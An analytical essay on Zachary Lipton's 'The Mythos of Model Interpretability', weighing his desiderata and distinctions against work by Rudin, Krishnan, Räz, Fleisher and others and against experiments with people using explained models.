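# Lipton's "The Mythos of Model Interpretability": what interpretability is supposed to mean

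## The essay and its first question: what is interpretability for?

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) is an essay by the computer scientist Zachary Lipton about what "interpretability" means in machine learning. Researchers often call a model interpretable, or say that it should be, but Lipton complains that they mean different things by the word and seldom say which.

The models in question come from supervised learning. A training program takes many examples with known answers, such as CT scans labelled by whether they show a tumour, and produces a model that predicts the answers for new scans. Developers hold back some of the examples to measure test accuracy, which is how often the finished model gets those examples right. Test accuracy can be high for bad reasons. If the only orange things in a collection of pictures are basketballs, a model can learn to label everything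 orange a basketball and still do well on the held-back pictures.

Some models look easier to understand than others. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight, then adds up the results and a constant (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). Logistic regression, a common linear model for yes-or-no questions, then turns the sum into a probability. If blood pressure is one of the inputs, anyone can look up its weight. A neural network stacks many layers of such sums with a nonlinear step between them, and a single weight in a middle layer has no obvious meaning. This is why people often claim that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are black boxes.

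Lipton set out to question that claim. In April 2015, as a PhD student at the University of California, San Diego, he published *The Myth of Model Interpretability* on the data-science site KDnuggets. His main example was a logistic regression model that diagnoses diabetes from thousands of inputs. One would expect sugar intake to have a positive weight, but if the inputs also include blood glucose, a far better predictor, training shifts the weight to blood glucose. With enough correlated inputs, an input that ought to raise the risk can even get a negative weight. Someone who reads the weights as facts about diabetes will draw wrong conclusions, and nobody could take in a million weights anyway. The later essay builds on another argument in the post. People can measure the accuracy of any model, even a black box, yet they call only some models interpretable, so they must mean something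 other than accuracy.

The post ends with four questions to ask in each case: why we want interpretability, which notion of it applies, what techniques might meet those goals, and what we would give up for it. The essay adds that anyone who claims interpretability should fix a definition and, if the claim rests on explanations produced after the fact, should name an objective and show that the explanations achieve it. Together these reduce to three questions for anyone who makes or judges such a claim: what the interpretability is for, which property of the model the claim concerns, and what evidence shows that the property serves the purpose. Lipton does not list these three questions himself; they condense his advice.

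The version of the essay for a workshop at the 2016 International Conference on Machine Learning gave four reasons for wanting interpretability. In a March 2017 revision, Lipton added a fifth, fair and ethical decisions, with a passage on credit scores and an argument that people should be able to contest what an algorithm decides about them. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) then appeared in the May–June issue of *ACM Queue* and in *Communications of the ACM* in October. For the magazine version, Lipton cut the passage on contestable decisions, except for a sentence in a new introduction about a loan applicant who might dispute a flawed premise. He also added several complaints that researchers offer explanations without any standard for what would make one correct.

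Every version of the essay opens with the same dilemma. Papers repeatedly call models interpretable without defining the word. Either everyone agrees on a definition that nobody has written down, or the term is ill-defined and the claims have "a quasi-scientific character" (2018 wording). Lipton concludes from the literature that the term is ill-defined.

The dilemma leaves out the possibility that people agree within each subfield but disagree across subfields. *Teaching and Critiquing Conceptualization and Operationalization in NLP* (Gautam, 2025) describes roughly this situation in research on language processing, where each subfield has its own shared understanding of words like "interpretability" and builds datasets and metrics on it without spelling it out. This does little to weaken Lipton's argument, since he concludes that the word covers several distinct ideas, but it does make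 the fault look milder than quasi-science.

Lipton's central argument explains why people keep using the word. The usual metrics for supervised models need only the model's predictions and the true answers, so someone who has a good score and still asks for interpretability must want something the score leaves out. The score can miss something because the aim is hard to write as a formula. A hiring model, for example, should serve productivity, ethics and the law, but nobody knows how to write a function that measures ethics. The score can also miss something because the world in which the model will work differs from its training data. An online shop may add products, tastes may change, or the model's own outputs may change how people behave.

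Stated this generally, the diagnosis is close to true by definition, since any unmet wish counts as an objective that the metric missed. I think it is still useful in practice. When someone says "we need an interpretable model", the diagnosis prompts us to ask which wish went unmet, and the answer may be that interpretability is the wrong remedy. Lipton suggests as much near the end of the essay, saying that richer loss functions (the quantities that training minimizes) and better metrics could close part of the gap.

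### Five reasons for wanting it

Lipton calls the reasons for wanting interpretability desiderata. The first is trust, which can mean several things. It may mean confidence that the model will perform well. If that only means confidence in its accuracy, a good test score is enough and interpretability is unnecessary. But the score may not help if we want confidence that the model serves the real objective. For example, a police force may trust a model to forecast crime accurately and still doubt that it accounts for racial bias in the training data, or for its own part in sending more officers to neighbourhoods that they already over-police.

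Trust may also mean feeling at ease with a model. Understanding the model can help people feel this way, even if it serves no other purpose. Or trust may mean being willing to hand over control, in which case it matters which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. Handing over control to a model that errs only where people also err isn't expected to make results worse, but errors on cases people get right are a reason to keep a human supervisor. Although this kind of trust is listed as a reason to want interpretability, it hardly requires any, because one can compare the model's mistakes with people's.

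Researchers who want interpretability for causality hope to learn about the world and not just about the model. A simple regression might find a strong association between thalidomide and birth defects, or between smoking and lung cancer. But supervised learning finds only associations, and an unobserved factor may cause both of the associated variables. So a scientist can use the model to form a hypothesis, which must then be tested by experiment.

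The essay's best example concerns transferability, the hope that a model will keep working in unfamiliar conditions. In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested machine learning for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one method, which learned readable if-then rules, produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this rule for triage could have marked asthmatics as safe to send home, depriving them of the treatment that had lowered their risk. Test accuracy would not have exposed the problem, because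 the same pattern held among the test patients.

The same model could be right for an insurer. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, points out that a company setting prices and reserves does better with a model that accounts for how asthmatics actually fare under present care. Only the use differs between the two cases, which is a direct reason to ask "what for?" first.

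A model can also fail in use because people adapt to it, and Lipton's example is the credit score. FICO trains its credit models with logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason. The inputs include how often applicants have paid late, how many accounts they have in good standing and their debt ratio. Applicants can improve the debt ratio by periodically requesting a higher credit limit while spending the same amount, and can add accounts by applying where they are likely to be accepted. FICO and Experian, a credit bureau, even suggest guides to raising one's rating. In the 2017 revision, Lipton observes that these tricks may not change anyone's underlying ability to repay, so scores may stop predicting repayment once people game them. The 2018 printings omit the word "not", and the argument doesn't make sense without it, because people who became better able to repay would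 deserve their higher scores.

FICO chose a kind of model that is considered interpretable, and applicants still game it. Quite possibly they find it easier because they can tell which inputs count.

Informativeness is the least demanding of the five goals. Sometimes a model only advises the person who makes the decision. A diagnosis model, for example, may help a doctor by pointing to similar past cases, even if it gives no insight into how it works.

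The last desideratum is fair and ethical decisions. Officials already use predictions of reoffending to decide whom to release or detain. High accuracy gives little assurance that these predictions do not discriminate by race, so people ask for interpretable models. In the 2017 revision, Lipton also argued that algorithmic decisions should be contestable. An explanation would then have to make falsifiable claims and come with a way to challenge them and get the decision changed. He added that published work on interpretability did little to address this. I think cutting this passage in 2018 was a loss, because contestability matters to the person whose loan or parole is at stake, while most of the other desiderata mainly concern people who build or use a model.

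### The doctor, the detractors and Krishnan

Lipton (2017) returns to the question of who wants what in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, a short paper for a symposium at the end of that year. It starts with an invented but familiar speech, which says that the neural network gives the right answer, but doctors want to know why, so they need interpretable models. Lipton considers the discomfort well founded but the speech a poor basis for a field of research. Few of the people who repeat it have asked doctors what they would not accept, or what they want instead. Some of the demands may be impossible to meet. If people insist that whoever decides on a loan must understand what a loan is, no explanation technique can make a supervised model meet that demand, because the model has no such understanding.

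According to Lipton, advocates of interpretability propose methods before defining the problem, and sometimes offer only an appealing picture as proof that a model is interpretable. They also blame neural networks for faults common to all supervised learning. Linear models don't account for fairness any more than neural networks do, and are no better at telling essential correlations from spurious ones.

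Lipton is equally dismissive of the detractors, who usually argue that it is unfair to ask more of machines when we let people make decisions with brains that are opaque too. He replies that everyone, in practice, asks other people to explain themselves. His example is that every speaker at the symposium could explain why they had submitted a paper and how they expected this to lead to a trip to California. The essay had a different emphasis, remarking that humans have none of the forms of transparency people demand of models. He says both sides go wrong by leaving the term undefined. A linear model is interpretable in the sense of being simple but not in the sense of explaining what in the world its predictions depend on, while nearly the reverse is true of a human decision-maker.

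In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan agrees that the word lacks a precise meaning for algorithms, but she also challenges the idea that there is an important "black box problem" to solve. People often want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. If they treat the opacity itself as the problem, they mistake one possible solution for the problem it was meant to solve, and stop looking for other solutions. A lender worried about discrimination, for example, can compare approvals and defaults across racial groups without examining how the model works.

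Krishnan also doubts that opening it would give people the reasons they want. *Against Interpretability* (Pedeferri, 2021), a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, quotes her comparison with a person who is asked why they gave an answer and describes "how their neurons are firing". That description may be accurate without justifying the answer.

Other philosophers disagree with parts of Krishnan's view. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) hold that neural networks are explainable and offer a theory of interpretability. *Justifiability and AI* draws a similar distinction between the reasons that move someone to act and the reasons that justify the act, but argues that a good explanation should give the first kind. Krishnan herself does not go so far as to say that people should abandon the concept of interpretability.

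The pneumonia case supports her objection up to a point. Once the team knew about the asthma problem, they didn't need interpretability to fix it. Caruana and colleagues list repairs that would have worked on the neural network, the most accurate model in the trial: retrain it without the asthmatics, remove the asthma input, or change the recorded outcomes for asthmatics to reflect the care they had received. The team might also have found the flaw without reading any model, by asking doctors beforehand which patients get special treatment, or by feeding the network the same patient with and without asthma and comparing the predictions.

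But someone has to think to check asthma first. The team noticed the problem because a readable rule looked wrong, and they rejected the network because they could not tell what else might be wrong with it. Perhaps pregnant women with pneumonia also get aggressive treatment, and the network had learned to recommend sending them home. The team chose logistic regression, where they could correct the weight on asthma by hand.

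That worry proved sound two decades later, when Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. The model adds up a separate curve for each input, plus a few terms for pairs of inputs, and a doctor can look at the graph for each one. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that patients with these conditions also did better because they received earlier and more aggressive care. Krishnan's advice to pursue the goal directly therefore works best when people can name both the goal and the ways of missing it. A readable model can help people find faults that nobody has listed, which a set of prepared checks may miss.

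Krishnan could answer that nobody looked inside the network. The team read a different model trained on the same records and inferred that the network shared its flaw, so they were really inspecting the data. That seems right to me, and Caruana also places the fault in the data rather than the machine learning. So a readable model can be useful for auditing the data, even if another model makes the predictions.

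The team's caution meant giving up some predictive performance, the kind of loss Lipton asked about in 2015. On one of the project's datasets, the network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen patient who survived, so this is a large gap. On the dataset with 14,199 patients, the network led by only about 0.02, and the newer readable model closed most of that gap. Being able to read a model also didn't guarantee that people would find every flaw. For example, anyone could read the rules produced by the rule learner from the 1990s, but none of them covered chest pain.

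## The second question: which property of the model is claimed?

A doctor could read each of the pneumonia models in a different way, by taking in an if-then rule at a glance, looking up a weight in the logistic regression, or studying the curve for one input. Lipton sorts the properties that make models interpretable into two groups, transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency means some understanding of how the model works. A post-hoc explanation is useful information drawn from a trained model, and it need not show how the model works.

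Lipton calls transparency of the whole model "simulatability." A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction, as they could for a linear model with five inputs.

A model is decomposable if each of its parts (every input, parameter and calculation) has an intuitive meaning. Lipton's example is a decision tree, which applies one yes-or-no test after another until it reaches a prediction. A point in the tree might represent all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Models with anonymous or heavily processed inputs are not decomposable, however simple their arithmetic.

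Algorithmic transparency concerns training. If we plot a linear model's error for every setting of its weights, we get a bowl with one lowest point (as long as no input is an exact combination of the others). So we can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on data nobody has collected yet, which might reassure a company that retrains its model automatically. The same plot for a neural network can have many dips, and no general proof guarantees that training will find a good one. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) describes proofs that training won't get stuck for very simple networks on some kinds of data, but it is unclear how far these proofs apply to the networks people use.

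### How size matters

A full decision tree of depth 20 has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁹ = 1,048,575 decision nodes, because the number of nodes doubles at each level. But a prediction for one patient takes 20 comparisons, which anyone could do in a few minutes. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the size of the model and one on the computation needed for a prediction. This tree does well only on the second. Someone who follows one patient through it learns why that patient got that prediction, but almost nothing about how the tree treats other patients.

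Size can also reverse the usual ranking of linear models and networks. A linear model with a million inputs needs a million multiplications per prediction. A network with 10 inputs, 5 hidden units and one output needs 55, plus a nonlinear step at each hidden unit. A person who takes ten seconds per multiplication would need about nine minutes for the network's multiplications and nearly four months of nonstop work for the linear model's. What counts as a "reasonable" time is subjective, but four months is clearly too long. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable.

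In *ML Interpretability*, the philosopher Tim Räz (2022) accepts the point about size but denies that it counts against linear models in particular. He argues that every kind of model gets harder to grasp as inputs are added, so interpretability is a matter of degree. Trees have the further problem that they can fit any finite dataset perfectly if they can grow without limit, so only small trees are interpretable. But a small tree can stay readable even when the data contain thousands of inputs, because it uses only a few of them.

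### Explanations after the fact

Lipton notes that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency. Nobody can step through the calculations in a colleague's brain, give each neuron a meaning, or prove what a medical education will produce. People do explain themselves, though, so if we call them interpretable, we must mean that they give post-hoc explanations. Lipton adds that people may make decisions by one process and explain them by another. Anyone who demands a transparent model because "a doctor could tell me why" is therefore asking for transparency that the doctor doesn't have.

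Lipton describes four common kinds of post-hoc explanation, the most familiar of which is text. Krening and colleagues (2016) proposed a system in which one model chooses actions in a game and a second describes the first model's situation in words. They trained the second model to imitate human players' explanations, so its sentences may sound plausible without describing how the first model chose its actions.

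Visualization is an attempt to show what a model has learned. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) altered pictures step by step to increase the activity of chosen units in an image classifier. Dog faces appeared all over some of the pictures, probably because the network had been trained on so many photographs of animals.

Local explanations cover one prediction, or a small neighbourhood around it. A saliency map, for example, marks the parts of an image where a change would most affect the output. It holds only for that image, and Lipton warns that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

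Explanation by example points to similar cases. A model that calls a tumour malignant might also show the doctor the earlier tumours it treats as most similar to this one. A program finds them by comparing the network's internal activity for the new scan with its activity for earlier ones.

All four post-hoc methods work on a finished model, so they don't reduce its accuracy. Lipton admits that the line between transparency and post-hoc explanation is not absolute, and Räz proposes a finer classification that specifies both what we want to explain and what we use to explain it. A rejected loan applicant may want to understand only the decision, not the model's inner workings, but the best explanation may still draw on those workings or on how the lender trained the model. Withholding that information merely because the applicant asked about something else would be a mistake.

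### What a linear weight means

People usually call linear models interpretable because they are decomposable, with one weight for each input. Lipton objects that the weights can change with the choice of inputs. For example, the weight on flu vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency. He gives no figures, so the numbers here are made up to show how this can happen.

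| Group | People | Flu cases | Risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old, vaccinated | 800 | 160 | 20% |
| Old, unvaccinated | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Young, vaccinated | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| Young, unvaccinated | 800 | 32 | 4% |

Vaccinated people have the lower risk of flu in both age groups. But suppose vaccination is the model's only input. Of the 1,000 vaccinated people, 164 caught flu (16.4%), compared with 92 of the 1,000 unvaccinated people (9.2%). The model therefore gives vaccination a weight of +7.2 percentage points, as if the vaccine caused flu. The weight is positive because most of the vaccinated people are old, and old people catch flu more often.

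If we add age as an input, the best-fitting linear model is:

risk in % = 4.8 + 22 × old − 6 × vaccinated

Here "old" and "vaccinated" are 1 for yes and 0 for no. The weight on vaccination is now −6, halfway between the true differences of −10 points for old people and −2 for young people, so it is wrong for both groups. The model even predicts a risk of −1.2% for vaccinated young people. We can fix this by adding a third input for people who are both old and vaccinated, but then the weight on vaccination changes again, to −2, and the new input gets a weight of −8.

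Models fitted to the same 2,000 people have now given weights of +7.2, −6 and −2, and each weight correctly describes what its own model calculates. Räz defends linear models by distinguishing understanding *of* a model from understanding *with* a model, which means using it to learn about the world. He accepts that the weights are fragile, but says that this affects only understanding *with* the model.

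That defence supports only part of the claim that linear weights need no further explanation. The weight in the one-input model shows that the model adds 7.2 points for vaccination. But a doctor reading the weight probably wants to know about flu, and Lipton's description of weights as strengths of association encourages doctors to interpret it that way. A weight measures an association only given the other inputs. To learn anything about the vaccine, the doctor needs to know which inputs the model includes, which relevant ones it leaves out, and why the remaining difference should be causal.

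### Linear models against deep networks

Lipton concludes that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep neural networks. Linear models have more algorithmic transparency, but they lose simulatability when they have too many inputs and decomposability when those inputs are heavily engineered.

The million-input example is weak support for this because it compares models with different numbers of inputs. When both models take the same inputs, the linear model is always easier to work through. With ten inputs, for example, it has 11 parameters, while the small network has 61.

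Lipton's better argument compares models of similar accuracy. Deep networks can often use raw data, while linear models need people to prepare more elaborate inputs. In work on clinical records, Lipton, Kale and Wetzel (2016) found that linear models could approach the accuracy of recurrent networks, which process measurements in sequence, only by giving up decomposability. A doctor understands a temperature reading but may find little meaning in an input that combines the average temperature, its trend and the number of missing readings.

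Still, Lipton is generous to the networks here, because his definition of decomposability requires meaningful parameters and calculations as well as meaningful inputs, and raw data provide only the inputs. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal parts, aims to find meanings for the parameters and calculations.

A model's name also doesn't settle how interpretable it is. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) points out that a very simple one-layer network is equivalent to linear regression. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) does give some formal support for the usual ranking of models by interpretability. It compares how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about why a model made a decision, and finds that, under standard assumptions,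 these questions are easier for a class of tree-like diagrams than for multilayer networks. But the standard categories of difficulty could not separate shallow networks from deep ones, and the paper does not claim to have found the right notion of interpretability.

Lipton also argues that deep networks have an advantage in some post-hoc explanations, because they learn rich internal representations that people can visualize or use to find similar cases. So he is right to reject the blanket claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks. But when a linear model does well on a task using a few plain inputs, it is still more transparent.

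### Rudin and the price of transparency

Lipton also concludes that choosing a transparent model may mean giving up predictive power. Building transparent models to win doctors' trust might get in the way of improving health care. He advises people who give up accuracy to make sure they are not merely conceding to "institutional biases against new methods".

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. When the data are structured and the inputs meaningful, simple models often perform about as well as complex ones. She therefore argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable from the start instead of explaining black boxes afterwards.

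Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin compares it with a machine-learned list of three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar accuracy and similar rates of both kinds of error. The short list also makes clerical mistakes less likely. If each of 130 entries has an independent 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of forms will contain at least one.

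This is a strong argument against buying COMPAS, but a weaker one against neural networks. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin says its documentation suggests people could interpret the model if the company published it. The more relevant evidence is her report that standard machine learning methods also predict reoffending about as well as interpretable ones.

She adds that interpretability can improve accuracy. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but the team improved performance significantly by interpreting the results, correcting the data and retraining.

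Finding a good simple model can be hard work. Rudin's approach is to search for the model that minimizes:

share of training examples it gets wrong + λ × size of the model

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is included only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Older methods add rules one at a time and may end up with 200 conditions where five would do. The program behind the three-rule list found the best possible list for the Florida data in under a minute, but such problems are computationally hard in general. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) suggests that if many different methods perform about equally well on a dataset, there may be many good models for it, including some that are interpretable. So developers should run the standard methods first to judge whether the search is worth the effort.

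The pneumonia records from the 1990s only partly support Rudin. Although the data were structured, the network clearly beat logistic regression on one dataset. On another, a newer readable model nearly matched the network. An old or poorly chosen simple model can therefore make transparency seem to reduce accuracy more than it does.

Her argument is weaker for images, language and other data without ready-made meaningful inputs. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts that the trade-off seems real in visual recognition, translation and game playing. Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, know of no proof that the trade-off exists in general, and doubt that one would be easy to find, because interpretability, unlike accuracy, has no precise definition. But they point out that machine learning is most useful where the data are unstructured. For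 AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, they think accuracy clearly matters more for now, because scientists are still far from understanding how proteins fold.

Rudin thinks some interpretability is possible for images without a loss of accuracy. Grote and Buchholz discuss a network for mammograms that compares parts of a new image with typical parts it has learned, and shows the doctor which areas it used. Its accuracy is close to the best. They note that "interpretable" is used in a different sense here. People call the model interpretable because it compares images in a way that doctors recognize, but it is still a deep network, too complex for a person to simulate.

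Rudin also argues against explaining black boxes with a second, simpler model. If the simpler model matched the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box. If it matches in 90% of cases, a tenth of the explanations are wrong. Even a close match can mislead, because the two models may use different variables. Age and criminal history correlate with race, so a rule that uses race could reproduce the predictions of a model that never uses it. Rudin says the news organization ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race.

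Fleisher replies that science relies on simplified models that are false in some respects. Students who learn Newton's mechanics understand why objects fall, even though general relativity is more accurate. This answers the objection that an explanation must match the original model perfectly. It doesn't help a defendant who asks whether a score used race, because in that case the simplified model is wrong about the use of race.

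Rudin suggests a law for certain high-stakes decisions that would forbid a black box whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organizations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Both proposals are compatible with Lipton's warning, since neither would require anyone to accept worse predictions. The reports would also provide the evidence needed to settle the argument case by case.

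### Can there be one definition?

To enforce such a law, officials would have to decide which models count as interpretable. Rudin says there can never be a single definition, because useful constraints differ between fields. Fleisher still proposes one. He calls a model interpretable for a stakeholder if that person can understand it well enough. On his account, grasping an explanation is enough for understanding, but a feeling of insight is not. To grasp an explanation, a person must accept it and be able to use its information about causes.

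This makes the audience part of the definition, so a model can be interpretable to its developer but not to the person it rejects. Lipton's distinctions are still needed. Fleisher defines transparency in the same way as interpretability, so a regulator would have to specify whether people must understand the whole calculation, the individual weights or the training, and how well they must understand it.

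Erasmus and colleagues apply the word "interpret" to explanations instead of models, and use it to mean turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. A complete list of a network's weights and calculations already explains its output, because the output follows from them. Adding weights makes this explanation harder to understand, but it is still an explanation. So if accuracy trades off with anything, it trades off with understandability, not explainability.

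The definition suits post-hoc methods well. An engineer might replace an unexplained variable with "radiologically white tissue", or explain one patient's result instead of the whole model. But an explanation can meet the definition even if no doctor or patient could use it, so most of the practical problem is deciding what counts as "understandable".

Räz doubts that one notion can cover even the models everyone considers interpretable. Someone who knows how a linear model responds to a change at one point knows how it responds everywhere. To understand a tree, one has to see how it divides the inputs into regions, and one can't infer what happens in one region from what happens in another. Only constant functions belong to both families. Some methods combine the two, but developers must decide how many extra terms are as bad as an extra split, and Räz finds no theoretical basis for that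 choice. He still hopes for a limited set of reasonable requests for explanation, each with its own acceptable answers.

A proposal from January 2026 is more ambitious. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, complain that Lipton and others provide no formal way to verify interpretability or design for it. They define it by four symmetries, meaning properties that stay the same under certain transformations:

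- **Inference equivariance:** a user can predict the model's output. Translating the input into the user's terms and predicting from there gives the same result as running the model and translating its output.
- **Information invariance:** the model can reduce the input to a much smaller summary without losing anything relevant to the task.
- **Concept-closure invariance:** the model's concepts pick out the same things as the user's. Translating "black" as the French "noir" passes, and translating it as "un" fails.
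- **Structural invariance:** the model has a form that the user can reason about.

The summary matters because nobody can check every possible input. A black-and-white image of only 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰. (The paper says this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is wrong, but it is still far too many to check.)

Barbiero and colleagues illustrate how form matters with a model that gives a high probability when exactly one of two inputs is on. A student who can think only in weighted sums cannot reproduce it, but a researcher who can also handle bends in a line can, so the model is interpretable to the researcher and not to the student.

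Barbiero and colleagues use such cases to answer the objection that interpretability depends too much on the user for a universal definition. Their formula is the same for everyone and includes the user as a variable. But they take the user's ways of reasoning as given, and in practice someone would have to study people to learn them. The definition also requires all four symmetries, so it covers only one demanding kind of transparency. It excludes many things people now call interpretable, including most post-hoc explanations that score the importance of each input.

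It also would not prevent the mistake in the flu example. A model that reduced each medical record to vaccination and sex could satisfy all four symmetries for anyone who can add and still give vaccination a positive weight because it left out age.

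## The third question: what evidence shows that the claim holds?

Lipton asks for a stated objective and evidence only when a claim of interpretability rests on post-hoc explanations. If a model is transparent in some sense, he says, its developers can show this directly. They can print the five weights of a linear model or prove that training reaches a unique solution. But nobody can tell whether a post-hoc explanation meets its objective just by looking at a coloured map or reading a fluent sentence.

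Lipton found little such evidence in the literature. Papers on text explanations and visualizations discussed their form and appeal but did not address what would make one correct, and sometimes reported which ones people preferred instead. He warned that a developer who tunes explanations until people like them may end up, deliberately or not, with plausible but misleading ones. He noted that people also give such explanations, as in university admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" often disguises racial or gender discrimination. Researchers now distinguish an explanation's plausibility, or how right it seems to people, from its faithfulness, or how well it matches what the model computes.

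In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim also complained that researchers relied on a "you'll know it when you see it" notion of interpretability. They proposed three levels of evaluation. The most convincing and most expensive is to have experts do the real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients, and compare the model's explanations with another person's. A cheaper one is to give laypeople a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from an input and an explanation. The cheapest involves no people and measures a stand-in for interpretability, such as how few inputs a model uses. This last level makes sense only if experiments with people have already shown that the stand-in correlates with something useful.

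### Experiments with people

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested two common stand-ins for interpretability, a small number of inputs and visible weights. In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some saw a model with two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) and others saw a model with eight. Within each group, half could see the weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom, and half saw only the predictions. A fifth group had no model. Everyone with a model saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so only the presentation differed. For each apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves.

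Participants who saw the weights of the two-input model were much better at guessing its predictions. The paper's test statistics imply that their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations smaller than in the other groups with a model. But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-input model; the difference of about 0.06 standard deviations could easily be chance. On ordinary apartments, participants did worse than the model, so they would have done better to follow it.

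Seeing the weights also made people slightly worse at catching a bad prediction. The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model overpriced because it added the full amount for every bathroom. Participants who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than those who could not, by about 0.2 standard deviations. In a second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, the difference was about 0.3 standard deviations.

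The third experiment did not repeat this result. Participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and afterwards those who saw the weights corrected its mistakes about as well as those who didn't. The researchers suspected that a screen full of numbers had distracted people from the apartment, so in the fourth experiment they warned half the participants when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the weights again did worse. With it, the gap vanished for one odd apartment and became too small to distinguish from chance for another. This fits the idea of information overload, but the warning would also help people who had missed the unusual combination for other reasons.

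These experiments support Lipton's demand for evidence but expose a weakness in his rule. The eight-input model with visible weights is simulatable by his definition, since anyone with a pencil could do the eight multiplications and a sum. Yet the people who saw it were worse at guessing its predictions than any other group, including those who saw no weights. A developer can show directly that people could work through a model, but needs an experiment to learn whether they will do so and whether it helps them.

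The researchers came up with the three-bathroom apartment by reading the weights and noticing how much the model added to the price for each bathroom. So transparency helped the people checking the model for faults, as it had helped the pneumonia team, even though it hindered people using the model to price apartments. All the participants were laypeople doing one kind of task, so doctors might react differently.

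Lipton later co-wrote *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), a study in which 173 people probed models that detect fake hotel reviews. People classify about 60% of these reviews correctly, compared with 88% for a linear model and 90% for BERT, a neural network for language. Participants guessed how the model would classify each review, then edited the review to lower the model's confidence while keeping the description of the stay the same.

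During training, some participants saw highlights on the words that supposedly mattered. For the linear model, the highlights came from its weights. For BERT, some groups saw local explanations from LIME or integrated gradients, two popular methods. LIME fits a small linear model to the network's behaviour around one review. Integrated gradients adds up each word's effect as the input changes from a neutral starting point to the actual review. Other groups saw the weights of a linear model trained to imitate BERT, and one of these groups also got a list of the 20 words most strongly linked to each verdict in that model. Nobody saw explanations during the test.

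| Model | Explanation during training | Verdicts guessed correctly | Verdicts flipped in test | Drop in confidence in test (points) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear | None | 53.1% | 15.0% | 5.9 |
| Linear | Its own weights | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.9 |
| BERT | None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| BERT | LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| BERT | Linear imitation | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
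| BERT | Linear imitation and word lists | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

No explanation reliably helped people guess the verdict, not even the linear model's own weights. Those weights may have helped people lower the model's confidence, but the estimated range for the three-point gain just includes zero. The imitation with word lists clearly helped people manipulate BERT in the test, while neither local method did.

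This result complicates Rudin's case against explaining a black box with a second, simpler model. The simpler model disagreed with BERT on about 12% of reviews, yet people learned from it how to change BERT's predictions. They tested their edits on BERT itself, so their success depended on how BERT responded. But the comparison puts the local methods at a disadvantage, because only one group received a list of words. With highlights alone, the simpler model's advantage was smaller and could be due to chance.

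### Testing the explanations themselves

Lipton and Henry Chai's December 2023 lecture at Carnegie Mellon University, *“Interpretable” Machine Learning*, points to a basic problem with local explanations. They observe that a model's output is all there is to say about it at one exact input. Anything more must describe its behaviour on other inputs, and someone has to choose those inputs and how to summarize the behaviour. LIME's results depend on which inputs count as nearby. Integrated gradients needs a starting point that represents "no signal", and for a picture, starting from a black image or from random noise gives different explanations of the same prediction. There is no way to tell which choice is right unless someone states what the explanation is for.

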